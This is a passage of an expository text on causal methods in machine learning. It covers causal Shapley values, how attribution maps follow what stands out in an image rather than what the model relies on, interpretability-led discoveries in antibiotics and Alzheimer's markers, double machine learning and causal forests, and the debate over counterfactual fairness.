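Researchers had already tried adding causal knowledge to Shapley values. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed the causal version in our first example, in which the expected output after revealing the features in S is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

One test of causal scores used a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, when the temperature was about 13 °C on both days. Marginal scores explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal scores also attributed part of each prediction to the season, because it affects the weather, and so distinguished a day that was cool for October from one that was mild for December.

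Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead had software reveal known causes before their effects, so that a cause gets credit for what it contributes through its effects. In a model of census incomes, they placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric one.

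They also reversed the order to look for discrimination in simulated university admissions. In one dataset, the university admitted fewer women only because more of them applied to a competitive department. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. With department revealed before gender, gender scored about zero in the first dataset but not in the second. Gender's ordinary Shapley values were nonzero in both datasets, so they couldn't distinguish the two cases.

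Martin and Haufe compared these methods on the breakfast example. The causal scores of Heskes and colleagues still treated a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. That is a fault if we want to learn about diabetes, but those scores describe the model's output, which does fall if breakfast gets larger and glucose stays the same. Asymmetric scores correctly gave breakfast zero once adapted to describe the outcome instead of the model. However, they can also give zero to an informative symptom if the disease causes it through another symptom.

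Two other methods (Jung et al., 2022; Janzing et al., 2024) gave both breakfast and glucose a score of zero. Martin and Haufe treat this as a limitation because glucose is useful for diagnosis. But zero is the correct score for both features if the question is what causes diabetes.

### Whether these methods assume what they should discover

All of these causal methods require users to supply causal knowledge, which is often what scientists hoped to get from the model. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that cc-Shapley needs the causal graph and that obtaining a valid one often takes expert knowledge.

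The objection is weaker when people know the order of events but not the size of their effects. For example, they know that breakfast comes before the blood test and that the season affects the weather. Heskes and colleagues need only a rough causal order for groups of features and a judgement about whether hidden common causes link the features within each group, rather than a full graph. Users of *shapr* (2025), a software package that calculates these scores, have to provide the same information.

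Algorithms can sometimes find the graph. Martin and Haufe simulated 3,000 random systems with eight features each and used the algorithm DirectLiNGAM to infer the arrows. The interventional calculation then removed the collider bias without any prior causal knowledge. But DirectLiNGAM is designed for linear relationships with noise that isn't normally distributed. The researchers built their simulations to meet those conditions, while few scientists can be sure that their own data meet them.

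A scientist can also compare a feature's importance in the model with its own association with the outcome, which doesn't require a graph. Breakfast would stand out because it is important in the model but unrelated to diabetes. Such a mismatch doesn't prove that a feature is only a suppressor. If an alarm sounds whenever exactly one of two switches is on, we can't tell from either switch alone whether the alarm is sounding, yet both switches affect it.

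The objection is strongest when the direction of an arrow is in doubt. In our first example, the second feature's causal score is 0.5 if it causes the first feature and 0 if it doesn't, although the data and the model are identical. The difference comes from the analyst's assumption, so the score isn't a discovery about what causes what. Frye and colleagues accept that wrong causal assumptions would cancel the benefits of their method, and they advise users to have an expert verify those assumptions. Even an assumption that looks harmless can change the scores. In an example from Heskes and colleagues that resembles the alarm, the two features have equal asymmetric scores until someone assumes that the first comes before the second. The first feature's score then falls to zero, even if it has no effect on the second.

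### Scores that follow what stands out

So far we have assumed that software calculates the scores correctly. For image models, it usually uses faster approximations, which may not show what the model has learned.

In a well-known case from 2019, a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures that a model had classified as horses. The watermark was more common in horse pictures, so many people took this as proof that such methods can expose a model's shortcuts. Clark and colleagues tested whether the method would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

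Researchers trained neural networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the first version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped distinguish the two. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. The researchers then ran five attribution methods on test images with and without the watermark, and measured how much importance the watermarked area received relative to the whole image.

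The first kind of network relied on the watermark. Its AUC was 0.92 on images like its training images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The attribution scores barely reflected this reliance. For all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks, the watermark area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent.

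| Comparing networks for which the watermark was and wasn't a clue | Share of variation in importance explained |
|---|---|
| Whether the test image had a watermark | 61–70% |
| Whether the watermark had been a clue in training | 2–3% |

Clark and colleagues conclude that how much something stands out in an image influences feature importance scores far more than how relevant it is to the task. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information about the network, produced similar maps.

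They also reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that dark pixels, rather than bright ones, had high values. The images and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged. Yet two of the methods, including one based on Shapley values, gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it. A third, integrated gradients, did so in two of the three settings. This is probably because integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's effect by the difference between its value and a reference value. If the reference is zero, pixels with high values tend to get high scores.

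A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not it had been a clue in training. The fifth, deconvolution, correctly responded to the changes only when lightness had been a clue.

The study covered one standard type of image network and used the methods' default settings, so it doesn't show that scores for tables of incomes and debts have the same fault. The researchers also didn't measure how much importance the cats and dogs themselves received. But an auditor can't conclude that a network relies on a watermark just because the watermark is highlighted. A better test is to change how often the watermark appears and measure accuracy again. AUC fell sharply for networks that had learned to use the watermark, but stayed at about 0.89 for networks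 trained with it equally common on cats and dogs.

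## How a model's findings are turned into tested causal conclusions

Clark and colleagues could test whether a network relied on a watermark by changing how often the watermark appeared. To learn about causes outside a model, scientists have to change something in the world or find a good substitute. Some interpret a trained model to get a hypothesis, then test that hypothesis in an experiment. Others build models specifically to estimate an effect from existing records, often because they can't run the experiment.

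### From chemical substructures to an antibiotic

Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, looked for compounds that stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections. They went from a trained model to live animals:

1. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory, both on the bacteria and on human liver, muscle and lung cells. About 1.3% of the compounds strongly inhibited the bacteria.
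2. They trained graph neural networks, which take a molecule's atoms and bonds as input, to predict whether a compound would inhibit the bacteria and whether it would harm each type of human cell.
3. They ran the networks on 12,076,365 compounds and looked for those with high predicted activity against the bacteria and low predicted toxicity.
4. They searched these molecules for the part behind the prediction. An algorithm removed pieces of a molecule in many different sequences, looking for a small remainder that the network still scored as a likely antibiotic. The researchers called this remainder a rationale, and treated compounds that shared one as a possible new class.
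5. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in the classes that came from rationales.

One class worked against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and the bacteria didn't easily become resistant to it. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, treatment reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold.

The explanation of how the compounds work came from further laboratory research, not from the networks. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong cites "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, an electrical and chemical difference across the cell membrane that bacteria use for energy. The team passed its findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit, for more analysis of the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use.

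The researchers decided which bacteria received the compounds, so the laboratory tests show that the compounds stop bacteria from growing. To test whether the shared substructure makes them work, chemists can alter it and leave the rest of the molecule unchanged. The compounds would still be antibiotics even if the algorithm had misidentified the basis for the networks' predictions. A misleading explanation at this stage wastes laboratory time, but it needn't lead to a false conclusion as long as someone runs the test.

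In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) discuss a drug study with a weaker test. The researchers trained random forests to distinguish compounds that act on two particular proteins from compounds that act on only one. Shapley values highlighted a caffeine structure inside several of the dual-action compounds. The researchers searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which a different set of caffeine-based molecules also acted on two proteins. Boge and Mosig think the only reasonable explanation is a real connection with caffeine.

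That seems too strong. The data included a few single-action compounds that contained caffeine, and the models misclassified nearly all of them, so caffeine alone doesn't seem to be enough. Chemists may also have been more likely to test caffeine-based molecules on both proteins. Boge and Mosig themselves suggest better tests, such as altering the caffeine structure or comparing large, varied groups of chemicals with and without it.

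### A possible marker of Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes a hypothesis that came from the internals of Pleiades, a network with 7 billion parameters. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades on human DNA and on methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Some of the data came from DNA fragments that circulate in the blood. Prima Mente then used Pleiades to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease from blood samples of 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

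Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks, wanted to know what the classifier relied on. Its researchers first trained simple models, called probes, which could recover a DNA fragment's methylation and length from Pleiades's activations. But a network may represent information that a classifier doesn't use, so the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few components from a large set, in the hope that each component will have a recognizable meaning. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, all strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers hadn't expected this, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and fragment length to cancer.

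To test the idea, they fitted a logistic regression to fragment lengths alone, without using Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the data. They built similar models from other measurements and tested all the models on 25 people from a different study.

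| Measurements used | AUC for the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about Alzheimer's disease, but with only 25 people, the intervals are too wide to establish that it is a better marker than methylation. The final classifier was no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which Goodfire takes as a sign that the classifier may be specific to Alzheimer's.

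Nobody tested why fragment length predicts the diagnosis. Goodfire acknowledges that it may reflect the disease or merely correlate with confounders, and that finding a biological mechanism would take experiments. For example, if clinics had stored patients' blood for longer than other people's, the DNA might have broken down more. The Parkinson's result doesn't rule this out, because a problem with how clinics handled the Alzheimer's samples might not affect a different dataset. If the disease does change fragment lengths, that would be enough for a diagnostic test, but it would give no reason to think that changing the fragments would help patients. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire claims a lot for a pilot study by calling the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data).

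### Networks that predict well without learning the mechanism

Biologists also want to use these networks to learn which genes control which others, but the results so far are poor. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. Many of their internal components matched known biology, such as groups of genes in the same pathway. Kendiukhov then compared the components with results from experiments that turned down individual genes. Transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on or off, and the components responded specifically to a factor's target genes for only 3 of 48 factors. Using data from several tissues raised this number to 5.

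Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, also switched off components inside the two networks and measured what changed further on. These were real interventions, but on the networks rather than on cells. The results matched the direction found in the gene experiments 56.4% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Kendiukhov concludes that the networks had learned which genes tend to be active together, not which ones control the others.

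In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) describe a similar failure in physics. Networks trained on the orbits of planets predicted the planets' paths accurately without learning Newton's mechanics. Posner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is that networks often haven't learned the mechanism, rather than that they are hard to read, so developers would have to encourage networks to learn it during training.

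Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more hopeful that scientists can extract causal mechanisms by combining explanation methods with causal reasoning, although they warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding. But several of the methods they recommend for discovery are designed from the start to produce simple models. SINDy, for example, searches a list of mathematical terms for the fewest that describe how a system changes over time. This approach is closer to what Posner and colleagues want than to interpreting a finished network.

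### Measuring whether interpretation helped

A successful experiment doesn't show that interpretation was necessary. Wong and colleagues' networks had already scored every compound, so the team could have just tested the ones with the highest scores. To find out what the rationales added, we need to compare the hit rate (the share of tested candidates that work) for candidates chosen with the help of rationales and for equally high-scoring candidates chosen without them. Beating the original screen's 1.3% hit rate wouldn't show that the rationales helped, because good predictions alone should improve on it.

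The higher share of active compounds in the rationale classes is evidence that interpretation helped, provided that the other compounds had similar scores and were equally unlike known antibiotics. Such comparisons need many tests. Suppose a laboratory tests 50 candidates of each kind and finds 10 active compounds with rationales and 5 without. If rationales were useless, a difference this large would still arise by chance about 16% of the time. With 200 of each and the same hit rates, it would arise about 0.5% of the time. Hits from a single chemical class are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated hits, because they may all work for the same reason.

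Hit rates don't measure every benefit. Unlike a list of high-scoring molecules, a shared substructure gives chemists something to modify when they want a safer or stronger drug.

There is no such comparison for the Alzheimer's marker. Researchers could have run the same regression on fragment lengths without examining Pleiades's internals, but interpretation gave them a reason to look at fragment lengths. Goodfire describes this role as "hypothesis triage". To measure its value, someone would have to count how often such leads hold up across many diseases, including the leads that nobody publishes.

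*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for genomic models, directly compares an interpretable model component with a classifier on the easier problem of detecting prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's. Developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, had reported an internal component that responded to prophages. *LAMBDA* tested this component on new genomes and found that it gave a clean signal in some and noise in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier based on the same model.

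### Double machine learning

When an experiment would be unethical or too expensive, researchers can try to estimate an effect from records. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, explains a method for this called double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues developed. In its simplest form it assumes that

Y = θT + g(X) + E₁

T = m(X) + E₂

where Y is the outcome, T the treatment and X the other recorded variables. The effect we want is θ. The functions g and m can be complicated, and E₁ and E₂ are variation that X doesn't explain. If ℓ(X) is the average outcome for people with given values of X, whatever their treatment, then ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X). Subtracting this from the first equation removes g:

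Y − ℓ(X) = θ × (T − m(X)) + E₁

Researchers can therefore estimate θ as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the outcome from X, leaving out the treatment.
2. Train another model to predict the treatment from X.
3. Subtract each model's predictions from what actually happened. The differences are called residuals.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the outcome residuals from the treatment residuals. Its slope is the estimate of θ.

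Researchers also split the sample so that neither model makes predictions for records it was trained on. They might divide the records into five parts, train on four, calculate residuals for the fifth, and repeat until every record has residuals. Without the split, a model that had memorized its training records would leave residuals close to zero, and the slope would be meaningless.

In the earlier hospital example, doctors treated 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Overall, 34% of severe patients and 9% of mild patients died.

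| Patients | Treatment residual | Average outcome residual (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 | 30 − 34 = −4 |
| Severe, untreated | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 50 − 34 = +16 |
| Mild, treated | 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| Mild, untreated | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 10 − 9 = +1 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of −12.5, the true average effect of the treatment.

Buijsman says that standard predictive models can't correctly estimate causal effects. A perfect model can, since the hospital's partial dependence plot also gave 12.5 points, but real models simplify in ways that suit prediction. If a model gives severity too little weight because treatment carries some of the same information, it will make the treatment look more dangerous than it is. Double machine learning is less sensitive to such mistakes, as we can see by making one or both of the hospital's models ignore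 severity.

| Outcome model | Treatment model | Estimated effect on deaths (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses severity | Uses severity | −12.5 |
| Ignores severity | Uses severity | −12.5 |
| Uses severity | Ignores severity | −8 |
| Ignores severity | Ignores severity | +7 |

The treatment appears harmful only when both models ignore severity. More generally, the two models' errors affect the estimate only after being multiplied together or squared, so small errors in both have little effect on it.

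Freiesleben and colleagues note that the method assumes all confounders are observed. Like a causal reading of a partial dependence plot, it also requires overlap between treated and untreated patients and an X that leaves out anything the treatment affects. The simple version also assumes that the treatment affects everyone equally. If doctors treated 95% of severe patients instead of 80%, the average reduction would still be 12.5 points, but the estimate would be only 8.4 because the line gives more weight to groups in which treatment varies more. Other versions avoid this problem.

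The pneumonia records left out treatment, so double machine learning would not have fixed the model, although Buijsman presents it as a case that calls for the method. Treatment is also a mediator in that case, not a confounder as Buijsman describes it.

A better example is a study of oil spills by Cao and colleagues (2022). They drew a causal graph of how chemical dispersants might affect the breakdown of oil by microbes, then used double machine learning to estimate the strength of each arrow. On average, dispersants increased the number and productivity of the cells that break down oil, but they slowed the breakdown in water with low salinity and sped it up in saltier water.

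### Causal trees and forests

Researchers can look for such differences with a causal tree, which Susan Athey and Guido Imbens introduced in *Recursive partitioning for heterogeneous causal effects* (2016). An ordinary decision tree sorts people into groups by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 60, chosen so that people in the same group have similar outcomes. In a causal tree, the questions are chosen so that the treatment's effect differs as much as possible between groups. If our hospital had assigned treatment by tossing a coin, the tree would split patients by severity, because treatment helps severe cases much more than mild ones. Within each final group, the estimated effect is the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people.

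When a researcher searches through many possible groups, the treatment will appear to work in some of them by chance. If the researcher tests 20 separate groups and the treatment does nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant effect at the usual 5% level. Athey and Imbens therefore use one part of the data to choose the groups and another to estimate the effects.

A single tree is easy to read but can change a lot if the data change slightly. A causal forest, which Stefan Wager and Athey developed, combines many trees grown on random parts of the data. To estimate the effect for a new patient x, software gives each past patient i a weight αᵢ(x), according to how often the two end up in the same group. A later version uses these weights with the residuals from double machine learning:

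τ(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) (Tᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − ℓ(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x) (Tᵢ − m(Xᵢ))²

This is the slope from before, except that patients similar to the new one count for more.

With observational records, causal trees and forests depend on the same assumptions about confounders and overlap. They need more data than an estimate of the average effect does, because each result relies mainly on similar patients. They show for whom a treatment works better, but not why. If a treatment works better for severe patients and most of them go to one hospital, a tree may split on hospital instead of severity, but transferring a mild patient there wouldn't make the treatment more effective.

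### What there is left to interpret

Statisticians call the outcome and treatment models in double machine learning nuisance models, because they are needed only to estimate the treatment's effect. These models can be completely opaque, since only their predictions enter the calculation. A readable causal tree helps doctors decide whom to treat, but they could also get an estimate for each patient from an unreadable causal forest.

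Interpretation can still help researchers decide which columns to check. If the treatment model relies heavily on one column, as it would on severity in our hospital, they should make sure that staff filled it in before treatment. Interpreting the models can't reveal a confounder that is missing from the data. Other scientists most need to see the causal graph and the reasons for choosing the variables in X.

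### Whether scientists need to understand the model

In 2022 the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that "link uncertainty", a lack of outside evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, prevents scientists from using the model to understand the world, rather than the model's opacity. As Boge and Mosig explain, one of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. Whether the model helps explain real segregation depends on evidence about how people choose where to live, not on how a programmer implements it.

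The example supports Sullivan less than it seems to, because anyone can understand Schelling's rule without seeing the code, and a large neural network may have no such rule. Boge and Mosig object that even a lot of good evidence may not be enough. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins accurately and is closely linked to data on real ones, but it doesn't give a mechanism that explains why proteins fold as they do. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that biologists can learn about proteins in general from such predictions, but deny that this amounts to understanding why proteins fold.

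Buijsman agrees with the criticisms of Sullivan and argues that machine learning can provide causal explanations when people build the models for that purpose. In the account of explanation Buijsman uses, scientists explain something by giving its cause and saying what would have happened if things had been different. A causal graph with estimated effects provides both kinds of information, while a predictive model usually provides neither. For example, the predictive model PkANN reproduces simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe to within 1%, but the explanation comes from the physics in the simulations. Buijsman thinks interpreting a predictive model can at best suggest explanations to test.

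The same objection applies to double machine learning, because the causal part of its explanation comes from whoever drew the graph. Buijsman replies that machine learning can find graphs too, but admits the results are unreliable. One method, run 100 times on the same data, found one true arrow in 54 runs and reversed it in 35. It also included the same false arrow in 95 runs.

Boge and Mosig put the emphasis on testing. They argue that an explanation based on interpreting a model counts as scientific only if it makes predictions that could turn out to be false, preferably ones that rival explanations don't share. They borrow a formula for how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

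power = (P(H | E) − P(H | not E)) / (P(H | E) + P(H | not E))

The result is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

To apply this to the Alzheimer's marker, suppose there are only two possible explanations, which we consider equally likely: the disease changes fragment lengths, or clinics handled patients' blood differently. If clinics in both studies might have made the same mistake, we would expect the marker to work on the 25 new people under either explanation, so that result has no power to separate them. Now suppose researchers collect new samples and handle them all identically. If the marker has a 90% chance of still working under the disease explanation and a 10% chance under the other, a positive result would give the disease explanation a power of (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

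Boge and Mosig also distinguish tests of what a model has learned from tests of how the world works. In one study, researchers trained a network to recognize images of tumours, then stained the tissue to check the regions it had highlighted. The regions contained tumour, which supported the researchers' explanation of the network but added nothing to what they knew about cancer.

Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to argue that we need explanations as well as tested effects. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled study that lemons cured scurvy, and the British navy began issuing them to all its sailors in 1797. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain the failures until scientists identified vitamin C.

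## When a judgement of fairness depends on causes

Auditors, like scientists, sometimes need to know what causes what in the world. Our invented lender rejects every applicant with a flagged postcode, so it approves 90% of group A but only 40% of group B. Whether that is unfair may depend on how postcodes came to matter, and we can imagine two histories.

In the segregation case, landlords and officials once kept group B in certain postcodes, and many of its members still live there. Loan officers used to refuse people from those postcodes, and the model learned the flag from their decisions. The postcode is unrelated to repayment, since 80% of applicants would repay whether or not they are flagged. Ferrara warns that real credit models can turn away creditworthy minority applicants in a similar way, because their training data reflect redlining, the historical practice of refusing to lend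 in minority neighbourhoods.

In the job-loss case, a large employer near the flagged postcodes is closing, so anyone who lives there is less likely to repay, whatever their group. 50% of flagged applicants would repay, compared with 90% of the rest.

The formula and its explanations are identical in both cases, yet many people would call the lender unfair in the segregation case and hesitate to do so in the job-loss case. One reason is that if the lender dropped the flag and lent to everyone, the share of borrowers who repay would stay at 80% in the segregation case but fall from 90% to 76% in the job-loss case. The lender can't tell from its own records which case is real, because it has never lent to a flagged applicant. It would need repayment records from a lender that has.

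### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test that asks whether a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different group. Unlike flipping the protected attribute in a record, their test also changes whatever group membership would have affected, such as the person's address. A model is counterfactually fair if

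P(Ŷ_{G←g}(U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_{G←g′}(U) = y | X = x, G = g)

for every decision y, every alternative group g′ and every kind of person. Ŷ is the decision, G the protected attribute and X the other features. U stands for background factors that the protected attribute doesn't affect. The left side is the probability of decision y for someone in group g with features x. The right side is the probability for the same person if they had been in group g′. Calculating it takes a causal model with an equation for each variable, and three steps:

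1. Work out what the person's record implies about U.
2. Change the person's group to g′.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group, including the decision.

For our lender, let U represent everything other than group that affects where people live, and suppose it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. People in group B have a flagged postcode if their U is below 0.6, and people in group A if theirs is below 0.1. A flagged applicant from group B must therefore have a U below 0.6, and there is a one in six chance that it is also below 0.1, so that they would have a flagged postcode in group A too. The lender refused this applicant, but there is a five in six chance that it would have approved them if they had been in group A, so it fails the test.

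It fails in the job-loss case as well as the segregation case, because group membership affects postcodes in both. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. They discuss a client who is more likely to default because prejudiced employers won't hire members of the client's group. The risk is real, but they would not let the lender base its decision on it, since it comes from a world that "punishes individuals in a way that is out of their control". They admit that this may sound unfair to banks, but reply that fair lending could help more businesses in the disadvantaged group succeed, which might gradually weaken the prejudice.

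The simplest way to pass the test is to use only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but sometimes a model has to read the protected attribute itself. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars more, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose that

liking for red = race + aggressiveness

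where race is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else. An insurer that set prices by liking for red would overcharge the group. It could avoid this by subtracting race. A driver from the group with an aggressiveness of 2 has a liking of 3, and subtracting 1 gives 2. In the other group, the driver's liking would have been 2, and subtracting 0 also gives 2. So the insurer's model is fair if it uses race and unfair if it doesn't.

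Kusner and colleagues tried a version of this on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex affected all of these, so they first predicted each student's earlier grades and exam score from race and sex, then used only the residuals to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. These figures may overstate the loss of accuracy, because if first-year grades are biased too, a model that reproduces the bias will match them better.

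*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness adds little to statistical parity (also called demographic parity). Kusner and colleagues themselves prove that models built from residuals like these satisfy statistical parity if the causal assumptions are right. They still want a test for individuals, because an average effect of zero could hide strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half.

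### When the fair policy is a lottery

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only their race and test score. The best admissions policy that met their version of counterfactual fairness gave every applicant the same chance of admission, regardless of score.

To see why, suppose the applicant most likely to be admitted has a 90% chance. Race affects schooling differently for different people, so with a different race this applicant might have had any test score. The average chance across all those scores must also be 90%. Since no score has a chance above 90%, every score in the other group must have a 90% chance. Every score in the applicant's own group must also have a 90% chance, by the same argument in reverse.

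A different policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the policy that meets the fairness rule. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, such an alternative exists for almost every possible population. Everyone would prefer it, however they weigh diversity against graduation.

Kusner and colleagues avoided a lottery for law students by assuming that race and sex shift everybody's scores by a fixed amount. A college could then pass the fairness test by using a different cut-off for each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. Their own result covers only people who judge a policy by who gets in and who graduates. Someone who thinks race should not influence admissions by any route, whatever the results, could still prefer the lottery.

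### Acceptable and unacceptable routes

In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. If sex influences the choice of department, it affects admission, and Berkeley fails counterfactual fairness, which requires sex to have zero total effect on admission. *SPARC* (2024) calls this kind of requirement too restrictive when a protected attribute can legitimately influence the outcome.

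Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a weaker requirement. Someone first classifies each route from the protected attribute to the decision as fair or unfair. Changing the attribute along only the unfair routes must then leave the decision unchanged. They regard the route through choice of department as fair.

In the simplest graph, the protected attribute affects the decision directly and through one mediator, M. The two effects are

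direct effect = E[Y_g(M(g′))] − E[Y_g′]

indirect effect = E[Y_g] − E[Y_g(M(g′))]

where Y_g(M(g′)) is the decision for someone in group g whose mediator has the value it would have had in group g′. For our lender, let g be group B, g′ group A and M the postcode flag. If members of group B had the postcodes of group A, the lender would approve 90% of them, so the direct effect is 90% − 90% = 0. The indirect effect is 40% − 90%, or −50 percentage points. The whole gap comes through postcodes, and the verdict depends on whether that route is acceptable.

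More detailed data can split one causal route into two. Suppose, in the job-loss case, that half of the flagged applicants work for the closing employer and only 10% of that half would repay, while the other half are as likely to repay as anyone else. A lender that asked about employers instead of postcodes would approve 95% of group A and 70% of group B, and 90% of its borrowers would still repay. The remaining 25-point gap in approval rates comes entirely from the job losses, because no one is rejected just for where they live.

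Chiappa and Gillam remove an unfair effect by correcting the features that carry it. If unfair treatment at school lowered a student's test score from 70 to 60, their system predicts as if the score were 70. An earlier method averaged over such features, which discarded the difference between a student who scored 60 and one who scored 90. The correction requires knowing how much unfair treatment lowered the score. If an unrecorded factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, ordinary regression can't estimate that amount.

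### Who decides which routes are acceptable

*A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) includes a graph in which race affects university admission through department, qualifications, hobbies and address, and presents some of these routes as fair and others as unfair. Records could help to show that the routes exist, but not which of them are fair. In an example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, the admissions committee makes that judgement, accepting the effect of race on how well prepared students are for college but rejecting an effect on test scores that comes from access to test coaching or from cultural bias in the test.

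The committee accepts its route because preparation is relevant, since it helps students graduate. Kusner and colleagues accept the Berkeley route because applicants choose their departments. These two reasons conflict in the job-loss case. Living near a failing employer is relevant to repayment, but many members of group B may live there because of past segregation rather than choice. A lender that cares about relevance will accept the route, while a regulator that cares about choice may reject it, even if they agree on every arrow in the graph.

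It therefore matters who decides which routes are acceptable. If no law or regulator has done so, the model's developers will probably decide when they label the graph. A lender has an incentive to call a profitable route acceptable, so it should at least publish the graph and the reasons for each label.

### Whether race and sex can be causes

Some critics reject the causal graphs themselves. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to modularity, the assumption that one can change one arrow in a graph and leave the rest as they were. They compare sex to being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, they argue, so a researcher can't draw arrows to them from "Catholic" and then measure the effect of being Catholic without them. In the same way, the fact that more men than women apply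 to study mathematics is, in their view, part of what sex means in our society, so we can't remove it and expect sex to mean the same thing.

They also argue that these social patterns make sex discrimination distinctively wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but we don't have a special concept of earlobe discrimination because nothing else in those people's lives depends on their earlobes. If an analyst strips away every social consequence of sex to isolate its "direct effect", what remains is a trait like attached earlobes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal graphs with diagrams of what makes up a social category, so that people can debate which ways of acting on it are wrong. They don't offer a test that an auditor could run on a lender.

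Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating race and sex as causes. They see an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which are easy to make. For example, changing the name on a job application changes the race that an employer perceives. This is a good defence of experiments like those on hiring models, but it helps much less with our lender, which never sees a name. Group membership influenced applicants' addresses long before they applied, and changing the application form can't undo that influence.

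Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reject the defence because people disagree about what race is, and therefore about what the perception of race is. Some have treated race as a biological trait, some deny that races exist, and others think societies created races through history and political power. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that only the biological view fits the idea of changing a person's race while keeping almost everything else about them the same, and that this view is scientifically outdated.

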